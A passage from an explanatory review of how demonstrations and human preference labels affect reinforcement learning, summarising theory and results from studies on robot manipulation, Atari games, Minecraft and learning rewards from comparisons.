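| 50% | 2 | No guarantee | 0.11 |

If the demonstrator slips once per hundred steps, cloning is guaranteed only half the possible return. More data would not raise that guarantee, because the clone learns to slip as often as the demonstrator does. For offline RL, both terms shrink towards zero as the data grows. These are worst-case guarantees, and a clone that always took the most common recorded action would leave out rare slips and might do much better.

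Offline RL has no advantage over cloning on perfect data. Kumar and colleagues prove that when C* = 1, no method working from recordings alone can guarantee a shortfall much below |S| · H / N, and cloning already achieves that. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, and rewards recorded in other states give no information about them.

Reward becomes useful when the task or the data have more structure. One example is a task with few *critical states*, which are states where only a few actions work. A robot approaching an object can take many routes, but must close its gripper precisely. A policy trained with the recorded rewards can learn that most routes are good enough, while a cloned policy reproduces the demonstrator's particular mix of them. Reward helps less with a task like walking along a cliff edge, where every step is critical and there is little choice of action.

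Imperfect recordings can also be better training material than perfect ones, provided the agent uses their rewards. They include states just off the ideal route, and they show which actions lead back to it and which lead to failure. An agent can also combine the good parts of several failed attempts. If the data cover every state that the optimal policy visits regularly, the bound on how far offline RL falls short of the optimal return grows as √H, where H is the length of the task. The bound for cloning an expert grows as H, so the advantage of offline RL increases with longer tasks. Both bounds assume that the return is at most 1 however long the attempt lasts, as it is with a sparse reward.

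Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline RL method. The table shows success rates for equal amounts of data within each task. The noisy data came from an error-prone version of the script.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | Script | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
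| Close, open and grasp | Script | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | Script | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Hammer | Human | 71.0% | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Door | Human | 86.3% | 79.1% | Not tested |
| Pen | Human | 73.0% | 74.1% | Not tested |

On the scripted tasks, noisy data with rewards beat expert data by a wide margin. On the human recordings, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On a fourth human task, moving an object, both methods scored zero. CQL also needed careful tuning, which the researchers did without further practice in the environment. Untuned, it scored 62.5% on Hammer and 70.3% on Door, below cloning on both. The evidence for using recorded rewards is therefore much stronger for scripted tasks than for human recordings.

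### What an operator's skill is worth

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured human skill directly in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, a study known as robomimic. People remotely steered robot arms through tasks ranging from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. Six operators of different ability each recorded 50 demonstrations of the simulated tasks. The table compares clones trained on 100 demonstrations from two operators at each skill level. "With memory" means the network also carries information forward from earlier observations.

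| Task and method | Inexperienced | Adequate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can, cloning | 56.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Move a can, cloning with memory | 92.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Put a square nut on a rod, cloning | 22.0% | 27.3% | 58.7% |
| Put a square nut on a rod, cloning with memory | 39.3% | 45.3% | 66.0% |

Skill mattered most on the nut task, which requires precision. On the can task, the better network almost cancelled the difference between operators.

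Adding poor demonstrations to good ones could help or hurt, depending on the network. When the researchers added the inexperienced operators' 100 nut demonstrations to the experienced operators' 100, the network with memory improved from 66.0% to 73.3%, while the one without memory fell from 58.7% to 46.7%. With 200 demonstrations from a single skilled operator, the network with memory reached 84.0%. More demonstrations did not make up for less skill, as the same network reached only 78.0% with 300 demonstrations from all six operators.

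The number needed also depended on the task. Success on lifting and on moving the can stayed between 75% and 100% with only a fifth of the demonstrations (40 or 60). Even halving the data substantially reduced performance on the nut task and on one where two arms pass a hammer between them.

Mandlekar and colleagues then compared human recordings with recordings of a reinforcement learning (RL) agent at various stages of its training. The source of the data mattered a lot for Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ), another offline RL method.

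| Task | Source of recordings | Cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Machine | 65.3% | 91.3% |
| Move a can | Machine | 64.7% | 75.3% |
| Move a can | One skilled person | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| Square nut | One skilled person | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Square nut | Six people of mixed skill | 52.7% | 14.0% |

In theory, recorded rewards should help most when the data is of mixed quality, but they did so only with the machine's recordings, not with people's. To make good and bad attempts as easy as possible to tell apart, one operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, once placing the can correctly and once throwing it out of the bin. Cloning, which copies both kinds of attempt, succeeded 64.0% of the time. BCQ, which could use the rewards to distinguish them, succeeded only 44.7% of the time.

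The researchers suggest that memory is part of the answer, since people act on what happened earlier as well as on what they see now. IRIS, which combines memory with value estimates, reached 75.3% on the paired recordings, against 70.0% for cloning with memory. Kumar and colleagues' later results suggest that poor tuning is another part, because tuned CQL roughly matched cloning on their human recordings. But they used different tasks, so the question remains open. A forecaster should not assume that results with scripted or machine-made demonstrations carry over to human ones.

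In Robomimic, reward-only training failed on the nut, hammer and tool tasks even after the researchers substantially tuned their reinforcement learning algorithm, so they made no machine-generated recordings for these tasks. Cloning with memory reached success rates of 84%, 71% and 67% on them (the last from camera images). All these rates come from the best version of the network saved during training. Choosing a version without testing each one on the task reduced the success rate by between 10% and 100% of its value, which matters for physical robots because every test takes time.

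### Demonstrations the agent cannot copy

Even a perfect demonstrator can be a poor teacher if they know something the agent does not. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. One door hides a reward of 1 and opens with a long code that never changes. The other three are unlocked. One of these hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide a penalty of 2, and their positions are shuffled before each episode. The demonstrator knows where the reward of 2 is and goes straight to it. The agent doesn't know, and it sees each unlocked door opened equally often, so by imitation it learns to pick one at random and earns −0.67 on average. Its best policy is to enter the code, but none of the demonstrations show this.

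In general, the clone's action probabilities are the average of the demonstrator's across situations the clone cannot tell apart. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the demonstrator and the clone the *imitation gap*. More demonstrations bring the clone closer to that average, but they do not close the gap.

The behaviour missing from demonstrations is often looking around. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that a demonstrator who already has the information never demonstrates how to get it. Suppose a goal lies at one end of a corridor, ten steps from the middle, and an agent starting in the middle can see only one step ahead. A demonstrator who knows the right end walks directly there. An agent that imitates the demonstrator steps left or right at random until it sees an end, then walks to the goal, which takes 91 steps on average. Walking to one end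 and turning back if the goal isn't there would take an average of 19.

Weihs and colleagues also compared training with and without a teacher. Their teachers were programs that had more information than the agent, such as a shortest-path planner with a map. The first two rows of the table give the return (the maximum for crossing lava is 1), and the last two give success rates.

| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Both, without adapting the mix | ADVISOR |
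|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Cross a grid with rivers of lava | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Go to a given position in a house | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Find a type of object in a house | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

On the lava task, performance went from failure to near-perfect with the teacher. On the object search, adding imitation in a fixed proportion lowered success by almost 12 percentage points. This harm appeared only later in training. A tenth of the way through, the mixture and reward-only training had performed about equally, at 11.7% and 11.1%.

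ADVISOR, the researchers' own method, trains a plain clone alongside the agent. The agent imitates the teacher where the clone can reproduce the teacher's choice from what the agent sees, and learns from the reward elsewhere. As a similar pilot measurement, a forecaster could train a clone on some of the demonstrations and check how well it predicts the actions in the rest. *RAIL* (2026) gives the corresponding condition, which is that there is no gap if the teacher's extra observations make no difference to the teacher's action, given what the agent observes. Poor predictions can warn of a gap but don't prove one, because people also vary their actions where many would work equally well.

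A person demonstrating with their own hands may use a grip or a sense of touch that the robot lacks. Having the person control the robot remotely removes this difference, because every recorded action is one the robot can perform. Differences in sight and memory remain, but the agent's design can reduce them. On robomimic's hammer task, giving the network a memory raised success from 17.3% to 71.3%.

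Another option is to make the teacher easier to imitate. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) studies language-model agents whose teacher is an AI system with extra information. The more of that information the teacher uses, the better it performs and the harder it is to imitate. The proposed compromise keeps the teacher's actions close to those it would choose without the extra information.

### Demonstrator quality when the agent also practises

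An agent that goes on to practise can correct a demonstrator's mistakes, so quality affects how much practice the demonstrations save. Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, analysed this in a *bandit* problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards. They describe a demonstrator by two numbers. *Knowledgeability*, λ, determines how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs are: the error in each believed value has a standard deviation of 1/λ. *Deliberateness*, β, determines how reliably the demonstrator acts on those beliefs:

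P(choose option a) is proportional to exp(β × believed value of a)

With β = 1, this matches the formula for preference labels. If a demonstrator believes two options are worth 1 and 0, they choose the option they believe is better 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. If their beliefs are wrong, a more deliberate demonstrator only chooses the wrong option more consistently.

Good demonstrations help by narrowing the search. The researchers' bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, is roughly

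√(T · m · log m)

where T is the number of choices and m is the expected number of distinct options in the demonstrations. The formula omits the terms for the chance that the best option is missing. With 20 options and 1,000 choices, the bound without demonstrations is about 245. If competent demonstrations almost certainly narrow the field to two options, it drops to about 37.

In simulations with ten demonstrations and 1,000 choices, an agent that used only the recorded rewards improved slightly, however good the demonstrator was. An agent that also treated the demonstrator's choices as evidence, taking the demonstrator's competence into account, reduced its regret substantially, and by more when the demonstrator was more deliberate or knowledgeable. It still did well when it assumed the wrong level of competence.

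A forecaster can estimate deliberateness from how consistent the recorded choices are. Knowledgeability is much harder, because a single task provides only one sample of what the demonstrator believes. A consistent demonstrator may be consistently wrong, so a forecaster should check recorded scores as well as consistency. Bandits have no sequences of actions, so these results don't cover compounding error.

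*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2024) extends the analysis to tasks with many steps. It clones the demonstrations and then penalises the practising agent for moving away from the clone. The number of practice samples needed to find a near-optimal policy is at most proportional to

1 / (ε² · N_E)

where ε is the accepted shortfall and N_E is the number of expert demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations halves this bound. The result is for experts. Gong, Feng and colleagues, in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, found that imperfect demonstrations can bias later learning and that the same kind of penalty then restricts improvement further.

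*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) shows why even unlimited expert data may leave an agent with more to learn. Its bound on later regret depends on how uncertain the agent remains about the best action after seeing the data. If two possible versions of a task would produce the same expert data, the agent can tell them apart only through practice, however much of that data it has.

The value of preference labels depends on the labeler's competence in a similar way. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) uses the same two numbers, λ and β, to describe the person who compares the options. When a near-optimal judge provides a very large set of labels, total regret stops growing with the number of choices. Demonstrations from a weak human can make the agent perform worse than it would with no human at all, as Ibarz and colleagues found on the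 Atari racing game Enduro.

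## What did the comparisons on video games show?

Enduro is one of 57 games that researchers commonly use to compare training methods. The games run on the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. People can play all of them, but they vary widely in how hard they are to explore. An agent that presses buttons at random wins a few points in Pong, but its average score is below zero in Pitfall, where a jungle explorer hunts for treasure.

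### Forty-two games and one expert player

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) compared agents with and without demonstrations on 42 randomly selected games from this set. An expert game tester played each game three to twelve times. The recordings contain 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game, or 6 to 84 minutes of play at 15 decisions a second.

Their method, DQfD, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), an ε-greedy agent whose network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in state s. DQfD trains this network on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before it starts to play. Each update lowers a weighted sum of four losses:

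J = J₁ + J₁₀ + J_E + 0.00001 · J_L2

J₁ measures how far Q(s, a) is from the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. J₁₀ does the same over ten steps, so that a reward reaches the values of earlier actions sooner. J_L2 penalises large network weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small set of recordings. J_E is the imitation loss:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

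Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the demonstrator jumped, but the network assigns a value of 2.0 to jumping and 2.5 to running left, the highest-valued alternative. The loss is then (2.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 1.3. It reaches zero only when jumping is valued at least 0.8 higher than every other action.

The imitation loss matters because the recordings show what happens after only a few of the 18 possible actions in each situation. The network's values for the other actions are arbitrary, and some will be too high. Training on the first two losses alone would spread those errors to the values of earlier states.

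When the agent begins to play, it adds its own steps to the replay buffer that holds the demonstrations. Once the buffer is full, new steps replace the agent's oldest ones, but the demonstrations are never removed, and a priority bonus makes training sample them more often. On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, training sampled the demonstrations increasingly often, perhaps because they became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

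Hester and colleagues also changed the scale of the reward. Earlier DQNs had cut every reward down to at most 1, so a reward of 25,000 in Private Eye counted the same as a reward of 10. The new scale replaces each reward r with sign(r) · log(1 + |r|), so 25,000 becomes 10.1 and 10 becomes 2.4. This keeps some of the difference but still distorts the agent's objective, since a hundred rewards of 10 count for far more than one of 25,000. All the agents in the study trained on this scale, but the results use the ordinary game scores.

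### A lead on 41 games, then on 20

The reward-only agent was a strong version of DQN that also learned from ten-step returns. Over the first million steps, DQfD did better on 41 of the 42 games. The reward-only agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

The study also compares the agents over a longer run, using each one's average score over its best stretch of three million steps. DQfD was ahead on 20 games and the reward-only agent on 22. On eleven games, DQfD's score was within 5% of the other agent's. A forecast that demonstrations help on Atari would therefore have been right for almost every game at a million steps, but for only about half of them in a long run.

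The long-run differences were sometimes very large, in either direction. With demonstrations, the score on Hero rose from 22,290 to 105,929, but the score on Video Pinball fell from 101,340 to 19,123. On Road Runner, DQfD stayed ahead for 36 million steps, after which the two agents performed about equally, at around 50,000. That game had the fewest recorded demonstration steps, and its best demonstration scored only 20,200, whereas agents usually find a way to exploit the scoring that people don't use.

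Two other results from the study are easy to mistake for gains from demonstrations. DQfD outscored the best demonstration on 14 games, but the reward-only agent did so on 12, including 11 of those 14. DQfD also beat the earlier published agents in the comparison on 11 games, but the reward-only agent scored higher than DQfD on four of them (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar). The demonstrations cannot explain the improvement on those four, though the new reward scale and the ten-step returns might.

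The two agents also differed in more than the demonstrations. Only DQfD penalized large weights, which an agent without demonstrations could also have done. The early training, the imitation loss and the extra sampling of recorded steps all require demonstrations, but they are one way of using them among others, so the study measures the gain from demonstrations used in that way. On Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, Hester and colleagues also tried a simpler agent that only started with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, and it did much worse than DQfD.

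Imitation alone scored below the demonstrator on all 42 games. DQfD outscored imitation alone on 39 of them, with Pitfall, Private Eye and Solaris as the exceptions. On Private Eye, imitation alone scored 43,048 and DQfD scored 42,457, so almost all of DQfD's gain there came from copying the demonstrator.

### The same recordings with a stronger agent

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) used the same demonstrations on the same 42 games with a more powerful agent, Ape-X DQfD. It plays 128 copies of a game at once and draws a quarter of each training batch from the demonstrations. It also uses a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, which lets it plan over roughly 1,000 steps instead of 100. The table compares its scores with those of the earlier pair and of Ape-X DQN, a related agent that doesn't use demonstrations.

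| Game | Earlier agent, reward only | DQfD | Ape-X DQN, reward only | Ape-X DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.1 | 4,638 | 2,500 | 29,384 |
| Private Eye | 154 | 42,457 | 50 | 100,747 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 57 | −0.6 | 3,997 |
| Hero | 22,290 | 105,929 | 31,656 | 112,042 |
| Kangaroo | 13,567 | 14,682 | 1,416 | 47,677 |
| Q\*bert | 20,694 | 21,793 | 302,391 | 71,224 |
| Seaquest | 1,863 | 12,362 | 392,952 | 13,604 |
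| Enduro | 2,200 | 1,930 | 2,177 | 1,663 |

On the first four games, the agents with demonstrations do much better in both pairs. On Q\*bert and Seaquest, the agent with demonstrations does better in the weaker pair but worse in the stronger one. One explanation is that demonstrations help a weak learner on these games but hurt a strong one by keeping it close to human play when it could find better play by itself.

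The two Ape-X agents in the second pair also differ in their discount factor, their treatment of rewards and the number of games they play at once, so the pair is not a clean test of that idea. A somewhat larger network also raised the Seaquest score of the agent with demonstrations from 13,604 to 318,418, closing most of the gap.

Pohlen and colleagues ran a closer comparison on six games, in which they removed the demonstrations from their own agent and let it explore more. Its performance collapsed on the games with sparse rewards. On games that random exploration handles well, such as Seaquest, the demonstrations gave no benefit or did harm. They concluded that the bias from expert data helps on some games and hurts on others.

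### When the agent must also learn the reward

Ibarz and colleagues used the same expert's recordings on nine games. They withheld the game score, so their baseline is an agent with a learned reward, and their results do not measure the gain over training on the game score.

The agent first imitated the demonstrations, using the pretraining stage of DQfD. It then trained on rewards from the reward model while a script supplied new preference labels. In one version, the researchers also paired clips of the agent's first attempts with clips of the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. The table shows approximate scores after 50 million steps with the full set of 6,800 labels. The last column includes the automatic labels.

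| Game | Preferences only | Preferences plus demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | Much lower | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations helped greatly on the first four games. They made no significant difference on Beam Rider, Breakout and Pong. They may have hurt performance on Seaquest and did hurt it on Enduro, where the expert averaged only 641 points.

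On Q\*bert, the gain from demonstrations depended on where the agent's reward came from. Demonstrations improved the result by about 5% when Hester and colleagues trained on the game's own score, but more than doubled it when the agent had to learn its reward. In the learned-reward case, 1,100 labels with demonstrations also worked better than 6,800 without. Ibarz and colleagues argue that an agent exploring at random produces clips too similar for comparisons to reveal much. Demonstrations take the agent to more varied situations, so each label becomes more informative. That benefit disappears if the environment already supplies a reward, so the larger Q\*bert gain is not a sound basis for predicting a gain over reward-only training.

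A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as all of them. An episode of Montezuma's Revenge lasted about four minutes. Across the nine games, adding demonstrations typically halved the total human time (playing and labelling) needed to reach a given level of performance.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm on Enduro by gradually removing the imitation loss during training. This improved the score on Enduro but lowered performance on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Removing the imitation loss altogether made little difference to Ape-X DQfD. Pohlen and colleagues think this is because they had applied the loss only to the best demonstration for each game. Their agent still had all the recordings in its replay buffer, so it could learn from the recorded rewards without being trained directly to copy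 the expert's actions.

Demonstrations also introduced a new way for training to fail. Ibarz and colleagues covered the on-screen score so that the agent could not read it. When they accidentally covered it slightly differently in the recorded demonstrations and in the agent's own games, its scores fell to zero on the games that relied most on demonstrations.

### Learning the hard games without demonstrations

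The large gains on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were measured against agents that explored mostly by taking occasional random actions. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that one such agent, a plain DQN, still scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames. Novelty bonuses had already narrowed the gap by then. *Go-Explore* (2019) lists a score of 3,705 for a DQN with such a bonus, not far below DQfD's 4,638. Hester and colleagues could compare DQfD with this kind of agent on six hard exploration games, and DQfD did better on four.

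Go-Explore itself went much further. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier agents explored badly because they forgot how to reach promising places, or took so many random actions on the way that they never got back there. Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same image as one place, or *cell*.
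2. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has explored less, and restores the saved state of the game there.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive and updates old ones if it has found a better route to them.

After two billion frames, this search has produced sequences of actions that score well but would fail if the game responded a little differently. Go-Explore therefore trains a policy for another ten billion frames, using these sequences as demonstrations in place of ones made by a person. It does this with a modified version of the method that Salimans and Chen used on their human recording.

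A variant of Go-Explore that played its way back to each cell instead of restoring saved states scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, but its cells used extra information about the room and the character's position and keys. With the same kind of information and the ability to restore states, Go-Explore averaged 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, and adding a novelty bonus did not help. Go-Explore found successful sequences within 20 million frames, and 99% of its runs produced a reliable policy.

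Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, took a different approach that needs neither saved states nor demonstrations. Their agent learns 32 policies at once, each maximising a different mixture of the game's reward and a novelty bonus:

total reward = game reward + β · novelty bonus

The weight β ranges from 0 to 0.3, and each policy also has its own discount factor. Before every episode, a simple rule chooses a policy based on each one's recent scores. On some games, the agent can therefore explore first and concentrate on the score later, without a person deciding when to switch.

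Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. It passed that score on 51 of them within five billion frames, but the last, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues reduced this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). Their agent, MEME, uses every recorded attempt to update all of its policies, not just the one that made the attempt. It also passes information about rare rewards through the network faster. The table compares these agents with Ape-X DQfD, the only one that used human demonstrations.

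| Game | Average human | Ape-X DQfD | Go-Explore, 12 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion | MEME, 200 million | MEME, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 29,384 | 43,791 | 8,666 | 2,863 | 12,437 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 3,997 | 6,954 | 13,655 | 574 | 46,735 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100,747 | 95,756 | 79,348 | 64,145 | 100,799 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 112,042 | No final policy | 102,146 | 33,872 | 199,881 |
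| Q\*bert | 13,455 | 71,224 | No final policy | 437,607 | 96,190 | 238,454 |

Go-Explore's test was harder than the others because the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Under that rule, MEME's score after a billion frames fell to 9,429 on Montezuma's Revenge and 7,821 on Pitfall, and its Pitfall score varied greatly between runs.

With a large enough budget, an agent no longer needs demonstrations to make progress on any of these games. On Pitfall, Private Eye, Hero and Q\*bert, the best score without human data now equals or exceeds the best score with it. The result is less clear on Montezuma's Revenge, where Go-Explore beat Ape-X DQfD but the two agents that explore without saved states did not.

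Demonstrations probably still speed up learning, but by less than they once did. After a billion frames, Agent57 had scored only 200 on Montezuma's Revenge. MEME was far quicker, yet Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were still among the last games on which it passed the human score. The expert's recordings of those three games last between 12 and 39 minutes each. Nobody in these studies gave the recordings to Agent57 or MEME, so the time they would save a modern exploration agent has not been measured. MEME's designers tuned its settings on eight games that included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Hero, so it might take longer to learn an unfamiliar game of similar difficulty.

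### Diamonds in Minecraft

Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft is a longer task. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world, collects wood, makes a series of better tools, smelts iron and digs deep underground. A skilled person needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, trained an agent to play using videos of people playing. Online videos show the screen but not the player's key presses, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer the actions from the picture. The network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, which the researchers used to train a policy, VPT, by behaviour cloning. They then trained VPT further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item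 on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

In the study, an agent trained on reward alone earned almost nothing and never learned to collect wood reliably. With the same reward, an agent that started from a policy cloned from human video made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. A penalty for moving away from the cloned policy was important during this training because it kept the agent from losing skills it had not yet had a chance to use.

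Reward-only training failed even though the first reward required only a piece of wood. To break a log by hand, a player must keep attacking the same block for about three seconds, or 60 actions in a row. An agent choosing random keys and mouse movements almost never does this, so the reward was sparse in practice even though it covered intermediate steps.

DreamerV3, the agent introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), then collected diamonds without human data. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and learns how to act mostly from those predictions. In the 2025 version of the study, every trained agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although most episodes ended without one.

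DreamerV3's task was easier than VPT's in several ways. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions, and one action could craft a whole item, whereas VPT had to move the mouse through the game's menus. Blocks also broke much faster, so DreamerV3 did not have to hold down the attack button for 60 steps. Its episodes lasted up to 30 minutes instead of ten. DreamerV3 therefore showed that a better algorithm can find diamonds without demonstrations in this version of the game, but not that VPT did not need human video in the original version.

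Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, returned to human data and to the ordinary mouse and keyboard. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then trained inside that model without ever playing the real game. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute test episodes and an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed before mining diamonds, in 29%.

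| Agent | Human data | Practice in the real game | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 2,000 hours with recorded actions, 70,000 hours of video | About 17 billion steps | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 | None | 100 million steps | Short list of actions, faster block breaking | Every trained agent found a diamond at least once |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours with recorded actions | None | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |

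The success rates are not comparable because the goals, episode lengths and controls differ. The amounts of practice are more informative. At 20 steps a second, VPT practiced for the equivalent of about 27 years of play and DreamerV3 for 58 days, while Dreamer 4 had no practice in the real game. Reward-only training can't learn anything without practice, so Dreamer 4 needed human recordings regardless of how hard exploration might have been.

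## When do human preferences beat the native reward?

Demonstrations help an agent find the rewards that an environment offers. Preference labels replace those rewards with a learned one, and the benefit is less obvious when the environment already provides an exact reward. The learned reward may be easier to learn from because it credits progress as well as success. Or the native reward may not measure what people want, so maximising it would teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

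The native score still measures the gain from human preferences if the learned reward is only easier to learn from, but not if the native reward is wrong, because an agent that does what people want may then lose points. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) gives an example from drone flight. Engineers had written a shaped reward for a looping manoeuvre, but it agreed with a human annotator on only 60.7% of the pairs where the annotator had a preference, compared with 50% expected by chance. A policy trained on the annotator's labels flew the loop on a real drone.

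In such cases, people have to judge the finished behaviour, preferably without knowing which agent produced it. Another option is to count a behaviour chosen in advance. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) trained a cart to balance a pole using preference labels and recordings of random movement. The pole stayed up for an average of 111 out of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings.

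### From comparisons to a reward

The preference formula given earlier turns the total predicted rewards of two clips into the chance that a rater prefers one of them. If clip A totals 4 and clip B totals 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose A 95% of the time. Totals of 14 and 11 give the same 95%, so only differences in reward can be learned from the labels. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

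Raters also sometimes press the wrong key. When two clips' totals are ten points apart, the formula gives only a 1 in 22,000 chance that the rater picks the worse clip, so a single slip can distort the whole model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that raters answer at random 10% of the time. It replaces the formula's probability P with 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%.

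The formula is still a guess about how people choose. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) notes that it assumes a particular kind of structured noise. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares the formula with a *regret* model, in which people judge how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available. The two models can score a clip differently when the agent starts in a bad position but plays well.

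### Seven hundred labels on eight robot tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn familiar tasks without seeing their rewards. People compared clips throughout training, and their answers were used to keep updating the reward model. The eight simulated robot tasks included balancing a pendulum, reaching for a target and making various bodies run. For comparison, other agents trained on the true reward or on labels from a script that always chose the clip with more true reward.

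With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their learning was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The scripted labels were based only on the true reward, so better information can't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which would make the task easier to learn.

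Human labels were usually somewhere between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful. They did significantly better than scripted labels on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to run. Raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright and to consider its speed only after that. The native reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The gain on Ant therefore came from a hint in the instructions, and an engineer might have achieved the same by rewriting the bonus. Each task also had only one run with human labels, compared with five for the other methods.

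### The gain on Enduro depended on the algorithm

On seven Atari games, agents trained on labels had more trouble matching agents trained on the true reward. With scripted labels, they matched or came close to true-reward performance on Beam Rider and Pong, approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

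Enduro was the exception. In this racing game, the agent has to overtake other cars, but it rarely does so by exploring at random. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and an agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained on the game's own score.

Both of those agents used A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Ibarz and colleagues later used a version of DQN. They compared the two algorithms' scores without demonstrations, using a script to supply the labels.

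| Game | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 3,000 |

DQN learned Enduro from scripted labels, which contain no hints about progress. The reward-only agent of Hester and colleagues, also a version of DQN, scored 2,200. Human raters therefore made up for a weakness of A3C. Christiano and colleagues note that their result with human labels was comparable to DQN's. Someone forecasting from A3C's results would have expected a large gain from human labels on Enduro, but DQN had little left to gain.

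### How well-meant labels set traps

Raters who reward progress can also hurt an agent's performance. Ibarz and colleagues compared human and scripted labels on their nine games, using agents that also had demonstrations. The two kinds of label gave similar results on most games. Human labels did better only on Beam Rider, probably because the raters shaped the reward there too, and did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

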